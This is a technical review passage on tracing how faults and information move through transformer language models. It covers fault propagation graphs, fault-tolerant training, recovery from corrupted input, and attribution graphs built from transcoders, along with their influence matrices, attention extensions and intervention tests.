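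DEFault++ uses a fault propagation graph whose nodes are types of component, such as the attention scores or the normalisation. An arrow runs from A to B if B's equation uses A's output. A fault in the query, key and value projections can reach the attention scores through the queries and keys, and attention's output through the values. In a model that generates text, it can also reach later tokens through the cache. Other arrows follow the residual connections around a component. The graph also marks softmax, normalisation and activation functions as places where an error may shrink.

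To train the tool, Jahan, Rajput and their co-authors injected 4,096 faults into seven small models and fine-tuned each faulty version alongside a clean one. In the models that generate text, only 55% of the faults caused a statistically significant change in performance. Faults in the attention scores did so least often, which the team attributes to the softmax absorbing moderate changes.

DEFault++ groups its measurements by component and combines those of neighbouring components in the graph. These are its F1 scores for naming the faulty kind of component:

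| Graph | Encoder models | Text-generating models |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the equations | 0.850 | 0.868 |
| Same number of arrows, rewired at random | 0.770 | 0.807 |
| None | 0.742 | 0.788 |

So the arrows carry useful information about the architecture, but they mark only where an error could go. Jahan and colleagues acknowledge that better diagnosis doesn't show that errors in the trained models follow these paths.

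In an earlier study, *Can Hessian-Based Insights Support Fault Diagnosis in Attention-based Models?*, Jahan and Rahman (2025) tried to infer fault propagation from the training loss. They computed the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. They reported a value of −0.68 between a word-level and a sentence-level attention parameter, called it a strong correlation, and concluded that faults could spread from the first to the second.

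A second derivative is weaker evidence than that. It describes how the slope of the loss for one parameter changes when the other changes. It is the same in both directions, so it can't show which parameter affects which. It can also be large when neither affects the other. For example, if two heads in the same layer write a and b and the loss is (a + b − 1)², the mixed second derivative is 2, although neither head receives the other's output. The −0.68 isn't a correlation coefficient, because its size depends on the scale of the loss and the parameters.

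Jahan and Rahman also intervened on the word-level parameters. Adding noise to them raised the share of inconsistent predictions from 5% to 30%, and training them more slowly lowered it to 10%. These results show that the word-level parameters affect the output, but not that the effect passes through the sentence-level ones. The model was also a recurrent network with attention, not a transformer.

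### Training a model to tolerate faults

Chips use less energy at lower voltages but make more mistakes. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) examines whether language models could learn to work on such chips. It assumes a chip that adds up products in groups of four, detects when a group has gone wrong and discards it. An error of any size then has the same effect as setting the group's four products to zero.

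They simulated this during training by randomly zeroing blocks of four numbers, each with probability p, in the matrix multiplications of attention and the MLPs. The pattern changed for every sequence. They did not add faults to the residual additions, normalisation or embeddings. They tested seventeen fault rates from 0 to 0.2 on models with 7.9 million to 930 million parameters.

They express the result as a model's useful capacity. If a model with N parameters trained and run with faults predicts text as well as an ordinary fault-free model with η parameters, its relative capacity is η/N. A 100-million-parameter model that matches an ordinary one of 60 million would have a relative capacity of 0.6. With unlimited training data, their fitted law is

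ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where n is the logarithm of N divided by a fixed reference size, and the coefficients depend on the fault rate. Relative capacity first falls as models grow, reaches a minimum at n = c₁/(2c₂) and then rises.

If the models tolerated errors only by storing more and more copies of the same information, the useful share should keep shrinking. McCourt and colleagues therefore think larger models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code, in which redundancy takes up a fixed share of the whole. They haven't looked for such a code in the weights or activations.

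A curve with a positive n² term must rise eventually, so the formula can't be trusted far beyond the data. The rise also appears in the measurements once the team subtracts the estimated effect of limited training data. The effect of faults on much larger models depends on whether they raise the lowest loss a model can ever reach. If they raise it substantially, relative capacity would eventually fall towards zero, but models of up to a billion parameters are too small to show whether they do. Fault-tolerant models also need more training data, and the extra amount grows with the fault rate.

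Ordinary models performed badly under the same faults. Their predictions became less certain, the ranking of candidate tokens changed, and at high enough fault rates, models trained on more text did worse than models trained on less. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training. So although ordinary models can often offset one missing head or layer, this ability doesn't protect them against small faults spread throughout the network.

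These results apply to errors that the chip detects and turns into zeros, so they don't show that a model could learn to tolerate an undetected bit flip, such as one that turns 0.75 into 49,152.

### Recovering from corrupted input

An error can also enter through the input text. The main experiment in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* uses a small transformer with ten layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs, trained only on correct number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Garg and Beck replaced some of the numbers and checked whether the model still predicted the next number correctly. They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with damaged wording.

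To find where the corruption mattered, they patched clean states into the corrupted run at some positions in one layer. At the first layer, patching a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about twenty times as much as patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching intact positions had the larger effect, and patching corrupted ones had almost no effect. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the final position. The larger models showed the same sequence, at depths that varied with the task.

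This shows where the effects of the corruption travel, but not that the model has repaired anything. The prediction comes from the final position, so any effect on it must reach that position by the last layer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

A better indication of recovery is how closely the state at the final position resembles the state in a clean run. In the small model, the cosine similarity between the two stayed at about 0.95 through all layers when the prediction was right, and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it was wrong. The state in successful runs therefore stayed close to the clean state throughout, rather than moving away and returning at a particular depth. In the larger models the difference was less consistent, and some failed runs also stayed close to the clean state.

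Garg and Beck then tested whether recovery depends on particular attention heads. They made four, six or all eight heads spread their attention evenly over the text so far, one layer at a time. Accuracy on corrupted sequences stayed close to normal on average. They conclude that recovery relies on information accumulated in the residual stream rather than on any specialised head.

The experiment doesn't rule out specialised heads. An average over ten layers can hide one layer that matters a lot, and heads in other layers may perform the same function. The altered heads also kept passing on an average of the earlier tokens. Disabling heads in several layers at once would be a stronger test.

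Training on corrupted sequences helped, as it did with hardware faults. The original model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After further training on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, it took 90% corruption to reduce accuracy that far, and accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Further training with 90% corruption, however, lowered accuracy on clean sequences to 60%.

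### Vulnerability is not function

A faulty component can do serious damage even if removing it would barely affect the model. If a head writes nothing on a certain task, removing it doesn't change the answer, but a bit flip that makes it write 49,152 into the residual stream could ruin the answer. The damage depends on the size of the error and on the components after the head, so we can't infer from it what the head normally does.

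The recovery tests in BitFlipScope show the same contrast in real models. After finding the faulty block, Karamat and colleagues removed its whole contribution and measured accuracy on a broad set of exam questions.

| Model | Intact | One bit flipped | Faulty block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

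In the smaller model, one wrong bit lowered the score by 58 points, while removing the block lowered it by only 10. An engineer deciding what to protect needs the first figure, because it shows how much a fault can harm a model in use. The second is closer to what a circuit researcher wants to know.

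## Tracing effects between learned features

Removing a faulty block removes everything the block does, including what is irrelevant to the question being studied. Removing a head or an MLP has the same problem on a smaller scale, because each one does many unrelated jobs on different texts. The MLP in one layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, so an arrow from that MLP to a later one could represent many different effects.

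Single neurons are a finer unit, but many respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition. Some researchers therefore train a second network to find better units and trace effects between those units.

### What a learned feature is

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. An encoder matrix gives each direction an activation, most of which are zero, and a decoder matrix rebuilds the vector:

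a = threshold(W_enc x)

x̂ = W_dec a

The threshold function sets small values to zero. Training lowers the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and penalises active directions. Each entry of the vector a is a learned feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most, such as texts that mention Michael Jordan.

An autoencoder describes what a vector contains. A transcoder describes a computation, because it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

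predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) aₖ

They trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer language model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

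### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues then replaced every MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction and ran the result as a language model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

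The local replacement model is a closer copy of the original model, built to study a single prompt. It adds back whatever the transcoder missed, as a constant vector at each layer and position, and keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values in the original run. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, since the added vectors are specific to it.

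Apart from the features' thresholds, everything in this model is linear. The effect of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is therefore a simple product:

edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight(s → t)

The weight sums the effects along all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not through other features. If s has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to t's input. The contributions from all edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

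These edges make up an attribution graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the output logits and the error nodes, which stand for the vectors that the transcoder missed. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in which some words had scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

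The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter, but it can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary one-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced this path with features in the first layer that write to all the later ones. If the original model does amplify the signal layer by layer, the shorter graph reaches the right answer through different steps than the model uses.

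### The influence matrix

An edge measures only a direct effect. To include indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node. The entry A(t, s) of the resulting matrix is the share of node t's input that comes directly from node s.

Multiplying A by itself gives the two-step paths, since

A²(t, s) = Σ over nodes u of A(t, u) A(u, s)

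Likewise, A³ gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The sum ends after finitely many terms because no node feeds an earlier one. Write S for I + B, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying S by A gives every term of S except the first, so AS = S − I. Rearranging gives (I − A)S = I, and therefore

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output takes 0.5 of its input from a feature, 0.3 from the input token and 0.2 from an error node. The feature takes 0.8 of its input from the input token and 0.2 from a second error node.

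| Path | Influence on the output |
|---|---|
| Input → output | 0.3 |
| Input → feature → output | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Error → output | 0.2 |
| Error → feature → output | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

The input has a total influence of 0.7, and the two error nodes together have 0.3. The feature's influence of 0.5 overlaps with these figures because everything it passes on came from the input or an error node.

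Two scores, both defined in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), measure how much of a graph is free of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error node, which is 0.7 here. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. That share is 0.8 for both nodes here, so the completeness score is also 0.8.

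The replacement score falls as paths get longer. If every node on a five-step path gets 80% of its input from non-error sources, 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the influence traces back to the model's input. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got similar completeness scores with the cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and one-layer transcoders (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths probably account for much of the difference in replacement scores.

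Researchers also use influence to prune the graphs, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers completeness by about 20%.

Influence differs from total effect because the calculation discards signs. Two paths that nearly cancel both add to a feature's influence, so a feature can score high even if removing it hardly changes the output. Copy suppression would produce cancelling paths of this kind.

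### How well the graph predicts an intervention

The graph describes the local replacement model, which could reach the same activations as the original model by different means. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, in the original model. They compared each feature's influence on a later feature in the graph with the relative change in that later feature after the ablation, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

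So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which. But a rank correlation doesn't test the predicted sizes of the effects, and the researchers ignored the direction of each change. They also suppressed an ablated feature's contributions over a fixed range of three layers, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the stream at one token in both models, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in later activations. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because at a cosine similarity of 0.8, even the best rescaling of one vector leaves a squared error of 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the other's squared length.

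The discrepancies then compounded over the layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could become very wrong, more so with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a growing disturbance lengthens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales it down, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the value from before the disturbance.

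The problem may also come from how transcoders are trained. They are trained to match an MLP's output on natural inputs, but the response to a small disturbance depends on the Jacobian, which describes how the output changes around those inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how similar the Jacobians of one-layer transcoders are to those of the MLPs they approximate. In layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match.

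Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely matched a single neuron in the MLP. These features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the others together scored about 0.05. Most features also depended on the random starting weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two 256,000-feature transcoders that differed only in their starting weights, about 8% of the features in one had a close match in the other, and most of those corresponded to neurons.

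Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons are a better unit of analysis than most researchers assume. Ameisen and colleagues had found that keeping only the most active neurons gave a worse replacement model than using transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. After they trained one linear map to correct the output, the neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

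The case against transcoders is inconclusive. They still picked out fine distinctions that single neurons didn't, such as particular two-word phrases. Another type of transcoder also had a substantial number of features that recurred across training runs without matching a neuron. In two small cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, though this evidence is preliminary.

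### What reconstruction errors do to later layers

Error nodes let a graph match the original model exactly. Without them, reconstruction errors disturb every later layer. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* confirms an earlier finding that replacing the residual stream of GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving the stream the same distance in a random direction. In the earlier experiment, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer.

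This is weaker evidence than it seemed that autoencoders lose the information that matters most, because the random changes used as a baseline affected the model too little. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a uniformly random direction lies mostly among those the model barely uses. When Lee and Heimersheim drew random directions with the same statistics as real activations, or moved the stream towards other real activations, the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the reconstruction, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. Other layers still differed, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the whole gap.

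*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports an experiment that moves an activation step by step towards a target and records the step at which the output changes fastest. On average this was step 41.1 for another real activation, 41.5 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of that activation, and 52.5 for a random target. Later layers therefore respond to a reconstruction much as they respond to a natural activation. The reconstruction's errors are harder for these layers to absorb because they resemble a real change in content.

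The errors are also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders mostly fail on the same passages as smaller ones.

Prediction loss rises rapidly when several autoencoders are inserted into one model. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), five autoencoders at different layers raised the loss to almost 10 nats, which is worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency. (A loss of 10 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 22,000.) To address this, the paper trains small adjustments to the model's weights with all the autoencoders in place. This lets the model adapt to the errors, but the resulting circuit describes the adjusted model rather than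 the original.

### Dependence through attention patterns

Freezing the attention weights removes every dependence that runs through a query or a key. Ameisen and colleagues give a simple example:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong direct edges from features for "Sally" at the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct, since attention heads did copy the name. But the graph doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than to any other word, which is the part of the computation that makes it induction.

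Much of the IOI circuit would disappear in the same way, because its S-inhibition heads act mainly through the name movers' queries and its previous-token heads through the induction heads' keys. An intervention that also freezes attention blocks these links in the original model too, so it can't reveal that they are missing.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover these links. An attention score is a product of the streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

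score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W wⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the attending token, bⱼ and wⱼ are those of feature j at the attended token, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If 100 features are active at each token, there are 10,000 pairs, and the researcher lists the largest.

They also need to know which heads carry a given edge. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge spans, so they place a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and trace edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through several heads in parallel, but not through a chain of them.

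For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads computed their keys. Haiku then predicted other typical names for aunts instead of "Sally".

This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the other heads' attention could change in response, some of them apparently began to attend to the name in place of the altered heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the other heads' attention, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They attribute the difference to the Hydra effect, though they haven't examined it in detail.

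In another example, Haiku judges whether it is true that a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", but changes to "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". In both cases, strong edges run from "banana" to the later features that decide the answer. One set of heads carries these edges by attending to "banana" when the colour fits, and a different set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer to "No".

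The method is limited because the autoencoders don't replace the MLPs, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. The attention weights also come from a softmax, where raising one position's score lowers the weights on the others, so a full explanation has to cover why a head didn't attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the attention scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

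Other researchers replace the attention heads themselves. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into many small units, few of which are active at once. Combining these units with transcoders produced a full induction circuit in a two-layer model. In April 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released the same combination for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the resulting graphs, which have separate nodes for attention and list the pairs of features that determine where each one attends.

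*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also changes the model, giving GPT-2 extra training that removes most of its attention links so that there is less attention to explain. Accounting for 90% of an average edge between features took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the original. As with the adjusted weights, the resulting graph describes the retrained model rather than the original.

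### Before and after an intervention

An attribution graph is an exact breakdown of the local replacement model on one prompt, but it is only a hypothesis about the original model until interventions test it. The edges sum to the right activations, but this doesn't support the hypothesis, because the error nodes guarantee it even when the transcoder is poor.

Suppose the graph runs from feature A to B, from B to C, and from C to the output. To test it, an experimenter suppresses A's contribution to the MLP outputs up to the layer where B takes its input, and keeps attention frozen. B's input then changes by the amount the graph predicts, because the intervention repeats the linear calculation behind that prediction. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effect on B is therefore guaranteed by the method, and that the real test is whether C and the output also change.

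Their experiment on addition passes this test. Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues took the features for a number ending in 6 and set them to the negative of their normal values. The later features for the last digit became less active, those for the size of the sum mostly didn't, and Haiku answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the paths are largely separate. The 8 is harder to explain. It would fit if Haiku had added the remaining 9 to itself, but then suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, and it produced 91.

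Results like this establish that, on the tested prompt, a group of features affects later ones in the original model in the predicted direction. They are weak evidence of the effect's size in normal use, because the experimenters reversed the features instead of removing them, often had to push them even further to change the output, and usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. How far the features are pushed matters because Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments show that a later component can change from opposing an answer to supporting it as a signal goes from intact to reversed.

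A confirmed path can also leave out features whose inactivity affects the output. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for a familiar name switch them off. They are inactive on a question about Michael Jordan, so they don't appear in the graph, even though the model answers partly because they are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A backup that writes nothing in the intact model would be missing from the graph for the same reason.
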